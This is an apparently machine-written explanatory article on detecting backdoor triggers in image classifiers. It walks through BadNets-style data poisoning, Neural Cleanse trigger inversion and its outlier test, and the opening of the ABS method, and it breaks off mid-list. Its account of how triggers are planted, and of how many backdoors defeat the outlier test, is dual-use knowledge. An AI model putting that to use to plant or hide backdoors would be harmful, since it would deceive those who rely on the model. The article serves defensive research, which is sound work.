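# Backdoor trigger detection in image classifiers and whether the triggers found can be physically realised

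## What is a backdoor trigger, and how can a classifier be scanned for one?

A backdoor in an image classifier is hidden behaviour in the trained model. The model classifies ordinary images normally, but assigns any image containing a particular pattern, called the trigger, to a class chosen by an attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits the first attack of this kind to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. Backdoor detection means checking whether a model contains such behaviour before anyone relies on it. One family of detectors searches for the trigger by adjusting pixels until a small pattern forces every image into one class. The resulting pattern often looks nothing like a sticker or any other object, so researchers have had to ask what it reveals about the model and whether anyone could use it in front of a camera.

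### What an image classifier computes

A computer represents a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score per class. The example in Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, has ten classes. In the simplest design, each score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers. A deep neural network also turns pixels into class scores, but it uses many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear function between them, and may have millions of weights.

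The scores can be any numbers at all. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score $f_k$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The lecture notes *Linear Classifier* (2019) derive the cross-entropy loss from the same formula. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, so it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss over many labelled images.

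The adjustment relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number rises. Training adjusts the weights and keeps the images fixed, but the same calculus works with the weights fixed and the pixels adjustable. Suppose that in the three-class example, with the simplest design, one pixel has weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three classes, and the goal is for the model to assign the image to the third class. The slope for that pixel is 0.67 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.5 − 0.5, or about −0.34, so brightening the pixel by 0.1 lowers the loss for the third class by about 0.034. Gradient descent on the image adjusts all the pixels at once in this way, over many small steps. Defenders look for backdoors with the same method that attackers use to fool models.

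### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a trigger by poisoning the training data. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, illustrates this with a model that reads handwritten digits. The attacker wants a white square in the bottom right corner (the trigger) to make the model answer "4" (the target label). The attacker takes a training image of a 7, overwrites the corner pixels with white and changes the label from 7 to 4, does the same to a random share of the other training images, and then trains the model as normal. The altered images have little in common except the square, and the square predicts the label 4 very well, so training pushes the model towards answering "4" whenever the square is there.

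Gu and colleagues ran this kind of attack on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of digits. Their smallest trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every clean image. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained model, so a buyer who checks such a model on clean test images will see nothing wrong with it. The poisoned models failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of stamped images, and the attack still succeeded when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set.

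The standard measure of how well a trigger works is the attack success rate. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define it as the probability that a test image $x$, once it carries the trigger $\tau$, comes out as the target label:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x}\big[f(T(x;\tau)) = y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $T$ applies the trigger to an image. Measuring the attack success rate over all test images is slightly misleading. With ten equally common classes, a pattern that does nothing would still score about 10%, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Counting only images from the other classes avoids this. For example, if the target class is "4" and the classifier labels 873 of 900 stamped images of other digits as "4", the attack success rate is 97%.

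Relabelling is common but not essential. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels correct but, according to NIST, typically needs more poisoned images to get the same effect. Abbasi and colleagues survey attacks that edit the weights of a finished model instead of altering its training data, so the training set may contain no trace of the backdoor.

### Triggers, adversarial examples, universal perturbations and patches

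An attacker can also fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with. The oldest way to do this with neural networks is the adversarial example, an image that the attacker alters, usually too slightly for a person to notice, until the model misclassifies it. The attacker finds the alteration by gradient descent on the pixels and has to compute a new one for each image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, removed that restriction. They looked for a single faint layer of changes that, when added to images, would alter the model's answer on most of them. In one experiment, no pixel value could change by more than 10, against a typical maximum of about 250 in an image. Layers computed under this limit changed the labels of 78% to 94% of validation images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. The method counts any wrong answer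 as a success, but on the network whose errors they mapped in detail, most images were given one of a few dominant labels.

An adversarial patch covers part of the image completely and leaves the rest alone. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained one by solving

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $p$ onto image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale. The average runs over many images, places and transformations, so the optimisation favours a patch that sends almost any scene to the chosen class $\hat y$ wherever it sits. The model itself stays as it was.

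A planted trigger can behave much like an adversarial patch, in that both are local patterns that work on many images and produce one target label. Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks from backdoors by saying that an adversarial change works on only one image and requires no change to the model. The first point is wrong for universal perturbations and patches, but the second is correct. A planted trigger works because somebody trained the model to respond to it, while a patch exploits responses the model learned in honest training. The backdoor attacker therefore has much more freedom to choose how the trigger looks. For their traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues simply picked a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, whereas someone making a patch has to accept roughly what the optimisation produces, perhaps with some disguise. Detection is also harder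 because a pattern's success rate alone does not show whether it was planted.

### What the defender has to work with

A defender who scans a model for backdoors starts with the trained model and a small set of clean images. Wang and colleagues assume access to the network, a set of correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to run tests. Later papers make similar assumptions. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) assumes access to the model's parameters and a small dataset from the same distribution as the training data. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which scans adapted versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, assumes the defender is an outside security firm. The firm receives the architecture and weights, a list of classes that the attacker might have targeted and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which need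 not resemble the training data. It has no triggered images and no description of the trigger. Access to the weights matters in all three cases because the usual way of computing exact gradients requires them.

These assumptions follow from how organisations obtain models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a multi-year programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data.

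A defender who controls training can use other methods. *SCR* (2026) looks for poisoned samples in a training dataset. It assumes full access to the dataset, control over how the model trains on it and a small set of clean reference images. Activation clustering, an older technique of this type, groups the training images by the network's internal responses to them, in the hope that stamped images will form their own cluster. Someone who has received only the model's weights cannot use such filtering. NIST notes that it works better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data.

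A third option is to screen each incoming image while the model is in use. STRIP, one of the earlier methods that Reese and colleagues review, superimposes inputs and measures how uncertain the model's answers are, on the reasoning that a trigger overrides whatever else the image contains. The method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) needs even less than STRIP, detecting and removing triggers by querying the model without access to its weights or any clean samples. But screening can examine a trigger only after an attacker has sent one, while someone scanning a model before deployment has to find the backdoor without having seen it activated.

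### Searching for a trigger and measuring its size

Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. Even a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with 256 grey levels has 256⁹ possible patterns, about 5 × 10²¹, at each position in the image.

Trigger inversion replaces this enumeration with gradient descent. The defender picks a candidate target label and overlays the same adjustable pattern on all the clean images. The overlay consists of a mask $m$, which sets how strongly each pixel is overwritten on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern $\Delta$, which sets the colour. The defender adjusts both so that more of the images are classified as the candidate label, while a penalty keeps the mask small. The result is a recovered trigger for that label, and the defender repeats the search for the other labels. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a planted trigger acts as a shortcut. If a small square sends every image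 to "4", the smallest pattern that does so can be no larger than the square, so a label with an unusually small recovered trigger is suspect. This argument does not establish whether the recovered trigger looks like the planted one. It also depends on the pattern being fixed, so NIST expects trouble with triggers that change from image to image. Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion to be arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though it required a lot of computation.

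Everything in this comparison depends on what "small" means. Two measures are common. The L0 norm of a mask counts the entries that are not zero, and the L1 norm adds up their absolute values, which for a mask is just the sum of its entries. Three masks on a grid of nine pixels show how they differ:

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad
B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad
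C=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}
$$

Masks $A$ and $B$ both have an L0 norm of 4 and an L1 norm of 4. Mask $C$ is nonzero at every pixel, so its L0 norm is 9, the largest of the three, but its L1 norm is only 1.8, the smallest. Neither norm distinguishes the compact block in $A$ from the four scattered corners in $B$, because neither depends on which pixels are neighbours.

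The L0 norm matches the everyday idea of a small sticker more closely. Lecture slides by the Algorithmic Intelligence Lab (2022), a group at the Korean university KAIST, use it in a similar way for adversarial examples, where the attacker may change a limited number of pixels by any amount rather than all of them by a limited amount. But the L0 norm works badly with gradient descent. Lowering a mask entry from 0.9 to 0.8 does not change the number of nonzero entries, so the gradient is zero and does not guide the search. The same change lowers the L1 norm by 0.1, which is one good reason to use L1 instead.

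### What it means for a trigger to be physically realisable

A pattern is physically realisable if it keeps its effect when somebody makes it as a real object and photographs it under ordinary changes of distance, angle and light. NIST uses the term more loosely, for attacks that are feasible in the physical world, and cites printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition systems as an early example.

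Physical realisability is a much stricter requirement than success on image files. Someone editing a file can put an exact value at exact coordinates, but a sticker falls on different pixels in every photograph, and its recorded colours depend on the printer, the lighting and the camera. The one-pixel trigger on MNIST worked almost without fail in files, but its position is fixed relative to the image frame, so no mark on the paper would reliably reproduce it. Gu and colleagues also tried a Post-it note on a stop sign, which is already a physical object. Realisability is also a matter of degree. A pattern may work from two metres and fail from ten, so a claim that it is realisable means little without the test conditions and the attack success rate under them.

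Physical realisability also has to be judged separately for the planted trigger and the recovered one. An attacker may have trained the model on photographs of a real sticker, while the scanner returns scattered pixels that would be lost in printing and photographing. An evaluation of any such scanner should therefore check whether the search finds the planted trigger, a fragment of it, or some other pattern to which the model happens to respond. It should also check whether the pattern found could exist as an object in front of a camera.

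## How does Neural Cleanse search for a trigger?

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) is an early form of trigger inversion. It searches for a trigger once for each label, then looks for a label whose recovered trigger is unusually small. Researchers still use it as a baseline. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), a study of how compressing a model affects backdoor defences, includes it as one of five.

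### The shortcut argument

Wang and colleagues treat a classifier as dividing the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label. In a clean model, an image of a 7 normally has to change a lot before it crosses into the region for "4". Training on stamped images creates a shortcut, because adding the trigger is then enough to move an image into the target region.

Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest change that moves every image to label $i$, and let $|T|$ be the size of a trigger planted for the target label $t$. The argument is then

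$$\delta_t \;\le\; |T| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_i$$

The left-hand inequality holds almost by definition, since the planted trigger is one such change. The right-hand inequality is an assumption that forcing images into any other label takes a far larger change.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe Neural Cleanse as a search for the smallest adversarial patch for each label. They believe the method relies on the same assumption without stating it, namely that such patches are large in clean models while planted triggers are small. On this reading, an unusually small patch is only indirect evidence of tampering. Patch size is a less reliable sign if a small patch can also force some label in a clean model, or if the attacker plants a large trigger.

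### Stamping and scoring a candidate trigger

To test a candidate trigger, the defender blends it into every clean image. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and for colour channel $c$, the stamped value is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $m$ the mask and $\Delta$ the pattern. Suppose a pixel has a red intensity of 100 and the pattern's red value there is 255. A mask value of 0 leaves the red intensity at 100, a value of 1 replaces it with 255, and a value of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 255, or 138.75. The three colour channels of a pixel share one mask value but have separate pattern values. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the search therefore adjusts 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values.

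The search chooses $m$ and $\Delta$ to minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,\,f(x')\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

Here $X$ is the defender's set of clean images, $f$ is the classifier, $y_t$ is the candidate label and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The first term is small when the model gives the candidate label a high probability on the stamped images. The sum in the second term is the L1 norm of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of mask adds to the total. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took a $\lambda$ of 0.001 from the released Neural Cleanse code. At that value, a mask that fully covers 16 pixels adds 0.016, about as much as the cross-entropy rises when the model's probability for the candidate label drops from 99% to 97.5%.

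The attacks that Wang and colleagues set out to detect used masks containing only zeros and ones, since a sticker either covers a pixel or does not. A defender who kept to such masks would have to choose among 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of pixels, with no gradient to guide the choice. Letting the mask take any value from 0 to 1 gives every entry a slope. For a single image, and with $g_{i,j,c}$ standing for the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the stamped pixel, it is

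$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{i,j}} = \sum_c g_{i,j,c}\,(\Delta_{i,j,c}-x_{i,j,c}) + \lambda$$

where $L$ is the whole quantity to minimise. Gradient descent strengthens a pixel only if doing so lowers the average cross-entropy by more than $\lambda$ per unit of mask, and it fades every other pixel. The charge of $\lambda$ is the same whether the neighbouring pixels are in use or not, which is one reason why results can come out scattered. The slope for a pattern value is $m_{i,j}\,g_{i,j,c}$, which is almost zero wherever the mask is almost zero. The colours stored at those pixels therefore mean nothing, and a picture of the recovered trigger should show the product $m\cdot\Delta$ rather than the pattern alone.

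Plain gradient descent could push a mask entry to −0.3 or 1.4, which would make no sense as a degree of covering. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the file in the released code that runs the search, avoids this by adjusting an unrestricted number $w$ for each pixel and computing the mask from it:

$$m = \frac{\tanh(w)}{2} + \frac12$$

The code also includes a small constant to avoid infinite values. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so values of −2, 0 and 2 for $w$ give mask values of about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. The code computes the pattern with the same formula and multiplies the result by 255. The tanh curve is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so a mask entry changes more and more slowly as it approaches 0 or 1. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) uses the flat ends in a later method that has no separate mask. This method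 optimises a single perturbation, where one end of the tanh curve represents no change to a pixel and the other represents the largest possible change.

### Holding the success rate at 99%

The sizes of two recovered triggers are comparable only if the triggers work about equally well. With $\lambda$ too low, the search stops at a needlessly large mask. With $\lambda$ too high, it returns a tiny mask that fails on many images. A value that suits one label may be wrong for another, so Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during each search to keep the share of images classified as the candidate label above 99%. They report that detection is not sensitive to the exact threshold. The adjustment in Wang's code works as follows:

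1. $\lambda$ starts at 0, so the search begins by finding any pattern that works, however large.
2. After ten successive steps with at least 99% success, $\lambda$ takes its starting value.
3. From then on, ten successive steps at or above 99% multiply $\lambda$ by 1.5, and ten successive steps below 99% divide it by $1.5^{1.5}$, or about 1.84.
4. Whenever a step reaches 99% with a smaller mask than any before it, the code saves that mask and its pattern.
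5. The search ends once $\lambda$ has gone both up and down and the smallest mask has stopped shrinking appreciably for 20 steps, or when the allotted steps run out.

A comment in the file gives the downward factor as the square root of 1.5, about 1.22, but the code raises 1.5 to the power 1.5. An implementation based on the comment would therefore lower $\lambda$ more slowly than the original does. If no step reaches 99% success, the code returns the last mask instead of the best one, and the label is compared with the others using a pattern that misses the threshold. A careful user would check each label's success rate before trusting the size of its mask.

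Because of this adjustment, the success rate doesn't distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, so any evidence of a backdoor has to come from the size of the mask. *CLIP-Inspector* ran Neural Cleanse on a clean version of the image-text model CLIP and on versions with four kinds of backdoor. The recovered triggers succeeded on 99.3% to 99.6% of images in all five cases. The mask size for the suspect class was 575 to 4,896 in the backdoored models and 9,875 in the clean one.

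Later users have run the search with different settings. *Quantization Blindspots* sets $\lambda$ to 0.01, ten times the weight that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used, and allows 1,000 steps per class. Looking back on the TrojAI programme in 2026, Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, but they still list the need for careful tuning among its main limitations. Poor results for Neural Cleanse in later comparisons may therefore be partly due to the settings used.

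### The outlier test

A scan of a model with 43 labels produces 43 mask sizes, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Counting how many standard deviations it lies below the mean understates how unusual it is, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. For example, if five labels have mask sizes of 60, 62, 65, 70 and 16, the mean is 54.6 and the standard deviation is about 22, so 16 is only about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean.

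Wang and colleagues use the median instead. They compute the distance of every size from the median and then take the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). In the example the median size is 62, the distances are 2, 0, 3, 8 and 46, and the MAD is 3. The anomaly index of label $i$, whose mask has size $s_i$, is

$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{MAD}}$$

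The value of 16 now has an index of 46 / 4.45, or 10.3. The factor 1.4826 expresses the index in standard deviations. Half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD of such data is 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives the standard deviation. Real Statistics' *Identifying Outliers using MAD* also explains this conversion. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large masks because these only show that a label is hard to force.

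The authors' released code comes with a backdoored traffic-sign model and sample output from a scan of it. The median size over the labels is 64.47 and the scaled deviation is 13.24, which means that the MAD before scaling is about 8.93. Label 33 has a recovered trigger of size 16.12, so its index is

$$\frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = 3.65$$

The cut-off for this model is 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38. Only label 33 falls below it, so the code flags only that label. A mask cannot be smaller than zero, so no label in this model could score above 64.47 / 13.24, or 4.87. An index of 3.65 is therefore high on a scale with a fairly low maximum, and that maximum changes from model to model. If a model's mask sizes varied so much that the scaled deviation exceeded half the median, the test could not flag even a one-pixel trigger.

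Wang and colleagues say that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and they read an index above 3 as a 99.7% probability that the model is infected. These figures do not follow from the test. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, which would mean about one false alarm per scan among the 43 labels of a clean traffic-sign model. Wang and colleagues also note that mask sizes are not symmetrically distributed, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The threshold of 2 has to be justified by how well it separates clean models from backdoored ones in experiments.

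### Results on six backdoored models

The 2019 experiments covered six backdoored models. Wang and colleagues built four of them with the poisoning method from *BadNets*, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger, which covered about 1% to 2% of the image. They poisoned 10% to 20% of the training images. These models classified handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The planted triggers succeeded on 97.0% to 99.9% of test images, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

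The other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, recognise the faces of 2,622 people and came from the inventors of a different method, the Trojan Attack. The attacker, who does not need the original training data, designs a trigger that strongly activates particular neurons in a finished model, then retrains the model to connect those neurons with the target label. Both triggers covered about 7% of the image, one as a square and the other as text with a symbol, like a watermark.

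All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In every backdoored model, the mask for the target label was also much smaller than the smallest mask for any other label. The separation held when the search used half of the test images instead of the training set, and when the four models poisoned for the study had a trigger of randomly coloured pixels instead of a white square. The two Trojan models share one clean original, so the comparison involves only five different clean models, too few to estimate how often the method would wrongly flag a supplier's clean model.

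Identifying the target label was harder than identifying the infected model. Along with the real target, the test flagged 23 innocent labels on YouTube Face and one on Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, because they argue that the extra labels are easier to force than the rest, and they found that repairing those labels as well reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is a fair answer for someone who only wants to repair the model, but an investigator who wants to know which person the attacker planned to impersonate still has 24 candidates. A normal distribution would put about 29 of the 1,283 labels below the cut-off by chance, but none fell below it in the clean YouTube Face model. Poisoning may therefore have made some other faces easier to force too, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

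The outlier test also depends on most labels being clean. Neural Cleanse reports that the test became unreliable when more than 8 of the traffic-sign model's 43 labels had separate triggers planted for them. The searches still recovered triggers that looked like the planted ones, but the infected labels had become common enough to distort the median and spread used in the test. The limit was 3 of 10 labels for MNIST, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. An attacker who planted more backdoors than this could defeat the automatic test, but a person looking through the recovered triggers might still notice them.

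Neural Cleanse can also miss triggers when several share a target label, because it returns only one pattern per label. The paper tests this on a traffic-sign model trained to respond to nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target. One scan found only one of the nine, but three rounds of scanning and repairing brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. Reese and colleagues list this as a continuing weakness of trigger inversion.

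### How closely the recovered triggers match the planted ones

The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the originals, with success rates above 97.5% in all six models. Their size and appearance varied much more. The table gives the L1 norm of each planted and recovered mask.

| Model | Labels | Planted | Recovered | Recovered as share of planted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
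| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

In the four models with a white square, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted one. The shapes were roughly alike, but on MNIST and PubFig some pixels were missing, and in the colour models many of the recovered pixels were not white. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model does not necessarily learn the exact shape and colour of the trigger, so a slightly different pattern may activate the backdoor more effectively. Their other explanation is that the size penalty removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor.

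Neural Cleanse describes the trigger it recovered for PubFig as only slightly smaller than the original, but the mask's L1 norm is 70% smaller. That norm, 171, could come from 171 fully covered pixels, which would look like a square with holes, or from all 576 pixels at about 30% strength, which would look like a faint square. The two would behave very differently in print.

The match was much worse for the two Trojan models. The recovered triggers appeared in other parts of the image and did not resemble the planted ones. Neural Cleanse reports that they were at least ten times smaller than the originals, which is true for Trojan Square, but the Trojan Watermark trigger was only about six times smaller. Neural Cleanse attributes the difference to the way the Trojan Attack retrains the model around a few chosen neurons. This retraining also affects other neurons, which makes the model vulnerable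 to a wide range of patterns, and the search returns the smallest one it can find.

A comparison of neuron responses supports this explanation. For each model, Neural Cleanse lists the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to the planted trigger, and makes the same list for the recovered trigger. The overlap score is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either, so identical lists would score 1. The four models with a white square scored between 0.58 and 0.89, while Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark scored 0.10 and 0.12. In the Trojan models, therefore, most of the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger are not among those that respond most strongly to the planted one.

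This made the backdoor harder to remove. Switching off the 30% of neurons in the Trojan Square model most closely tied to the recovered trigger reduced that trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still succeeded on 87.3% of images. A defender who tested the repair only with the recovered trigger would have thought the model nearly safe.

Retraining gave better results. Neural Cleanse stamped the recovered trigger on some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained each model for one more pass through the data. The planted trigger's success rate then fell to 6.7% or less in all six models. In the four models with a white square, the same retraining on clean images alone left the planted trigger working at least 93% of the time, so the drop is good evidence that the recovered trigger captured something essential about the planted one. The drop is weak evidence for the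 two Trojan models. Retraining on clean images alone reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 10.9% in Trojan Square and to zero in Trojan Watermark, so almost any further training would have disrupted those backdoors.

The matches were also close because the planted triggers were solid-colour squares, always in the same corner. A mask fixed to the image frame can reproduce such a trigger almost exactly. If the trigger were an object that appeared in a different place in each photograph, there would be no single set of pixels for the search to find.

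### Running cost and early stopping

The time a scan takes grows with the number of labels, since each one needs its own search. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 14.6 seconds per label for YouTube Face on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. The Trojan models have twice as many labels, larger input images and deeper networks. A full scan of one could take up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per label.

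Neural Cleanse shortens the process by running all the searches briefly first, since each one finds an approximate answer within a few iterations and the remaining iterations only refine it. After every iteration, it ranks the labels by mask size and tracks the 100 with the smallest masks. The brief searches stop once more than 50 of those labels stay the same from one iteration to the next for ten iterations. The 100 leading labels then get a full search, as do another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. For the brief searches, a setting in Wang's code starts $\lambda$ at its usual initial value instead of zero. Otherwise, nothing would push the early masks to shrink, and their ranking would mean little.

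On YouTube Face, the preliminary stage took 35 minutes and the full searches another 44, for a total of about 1.3 hours, 75% less than the complete scan. The anomaly index hardly changed, at 3.92 compared with 3.91, and the number of innocent labels flagged fell from 23 to 9. The shortcut carries some risk, because a target label that looks ordinary in the first few iterations would probably never get a full search. On YouTube Face, the true target's rank settled after about 12 iterations, close to when the preliminary stage ended. The results for the two Trojan models also came from this shortened scan.

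Backdoors that affect only some classes take far more computation to find. An attacker might train a model to misread stop signs that carry a sticker but to classify other signs with the same sticker correctly. A search over images of all classes could miss such a trigger, so Wang and colleagues search separately for each pair of source and target labels. They showed that this works for one such backdoor on MNIST, where ten labels give 90 pairs. YouTube Face has more than 1.6 million pairs, and searching them all at 14.6 seconds each would take about nine months. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the extra computation to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, but they did not test one.

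## How does ABS use the model's neurons to guide the search?

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) based ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, on electrical brain stimulation, in which a researcher applies a current to part of a living brain and observes the response. ABS sets the output of one artificial neuron to a range of values and records how the class scores change. If changing a neuron's output can make the model assign images of every kind to the same class, that neuron may have learned to respond to a planted trigger. ABS then searches for a pattern of pixels that activates this neuron, whereas Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every label.

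### Varying one neuron at a time

A neuron's activation is the number it passes to the next layer. The example in the paper has two classes, airplane and car, and two neurons in the same layer, α and β. On an ordinary image, α has an activation of 20, β has 0, and the score for "car" is 0.1. The scanner holds β at 0, sets α to a series of values and runs the rest of the network for each one. When α reaches about 70, the car score jumps to 1.2 and the model classifies the image as a car. Varying β produces no such jump. In this model, the planted trigger works by raising α to 70, so the scanner has found that value without access to the trigger.

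Liu and colleagues call the curve of a class score against one neuron's activation a neuron stimulation function. Its shape follows from the way most image classifiers work. If $x$ is the activation being varied, a neuron in the next layer typically computes

$$f(x)=\max(0,\;w\,x+c)$$

where $w$ is the weight connecting the two neurons and $c$ collects everything that stays fixed. For a positive $w$, the result is zero until $x$ reaches $-c/w$ and then rises in a straight line. Adding several such functions gives a curve made of straight segments, which can include a peak. These invented weights reproduce the scores in the example:

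$$Z_{\text{car}}(x)=0.1+0.11\max(0,x-60)-0.22\max(0,x-70)$$

The car score stays at 0.1 until α reaches 60, climbs to 1.2 at 70 and is back at 0.1 by 80.

An exact calculation would have to find every bend in the curve. With $N$ neurons per layer and $k$ layers remaining, there may be on the order of $N^k$ bends, and the exact version took hours on a large network. ABS therefore samples the curve. It starts at the activation observed on the real image and moves outwards in both directions until the slopes stop changing. Where three neighbouring samples do not lie roughly on a line, it takes more samples between them. A narrow peak could still fall between two samples, so ABS uses slightly different sampling points for different classes. When it finds a bend in one class's curve, it samples the others more closely.

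This procedure needs very few images, and Liu and colleagues use only one per label. A planted trigger is supposed to work on any image, so varying the right neuron should reveal the same peak whichever image the scan starts with.

### Choosing the suspicious neurons

Many neurons raise some class score on some image, and most of them have nothing to do with a backdoor. To rank them, ABS first calculates how far each neuron can lift each label. Let $Z_\ell(x)$ be the ordinary score of label $\ell$ on image $x$, and $Z^{n}_\ell(a;x)$ the score after the scanner has set neuron $n$ to activation $a$. The lift is

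$$\mathrm{lift}_n(\ell)=\min_{x\,:\,y(x)\neq\ell}\Big[\max_a Z^{n}_\ell(a;x)-Z_\ell(x)\Big]$$

where $y(x)$ is the correct label of $x$, so images that already belong to label $\ell$ do not count. The neuron's rank depends on its largest lift minus its second-largest.

Taking the minimum over images filters out neurons that raise a class's score substantially on only some images. If a neuron raises the score for "car" by 12 on one image and by 0.5 on another, its average increase is 6.25 but its minimum is 0.5. A planted trigger has to work on nearly every image, so the neuron it activates should have a high minimum.

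ABS ranks neurons by the gap between their two largest lifts, which filters out neurons that represent a feature several classes share. Liu and colleagues show one such neuron in a clean part of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It raised labels 0 and 7 by similar amounts, while a neuron altered by the attack raised only label 0. If one neuron has top lifts of 9 and 8 and another has top lifts of 6 and 1, ranking by the largest lift would favour the first, but ABS picks the second because its gap is 5 rather than 1. The rule could miss a neuron that served two planted triggers with different target labels, since its gap would also be small.

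The paper's text describes a candidate as a neuron that raises the label's output when its activation falls within a specific range. The pseudocode is looser, because it takes the highest point of the curve separately for each image and never checks that the peaks occur at similar activations. A neuron could therefore qualify even if its curve peaks at an activation of 30 on one image and 200 on another.

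### Recovering a trigger from a neuron

A high lift is weak evidence of a backdoor by itself, because the scanner may have set the neuron to a value that no image could produce. In a backdoored model of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a harmless neuron whose curve looked much like that of the neuron carrying the backdoor. Across all the images they tried, including stamped ones, the harmless neuron never went above 1.8, which was too low to affect the label. The backdoor neuron reached 10.4 on a stamped image.

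ABS therefore takes the ten highest-ranked neurons and tries to find a pattern that activates each of them. It stamps the pattern on the image with a mask, as Neural Cleanse does, and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{cost}=w_1 f_2-w_2 f_1+w_3\sum_{i,j}m_{i,j}-w_4\,\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $x$ the original image, $x'$ the stamped one and $w_1$ to $w_4$ are fixed weights. The terms do the following:

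- $-w_2 f_1$ rewards a high activation $f_1$ in the chosen neuron.
- $w_1 f_2$ penalises changes in the other neurons of the same layer. It reproduces the conditions of the earlier test, in which only one neuron moved. The pseudocode subtracts the old activations from the new ones without taking absolute values, so read literally it also rewards lowering the other neurons.
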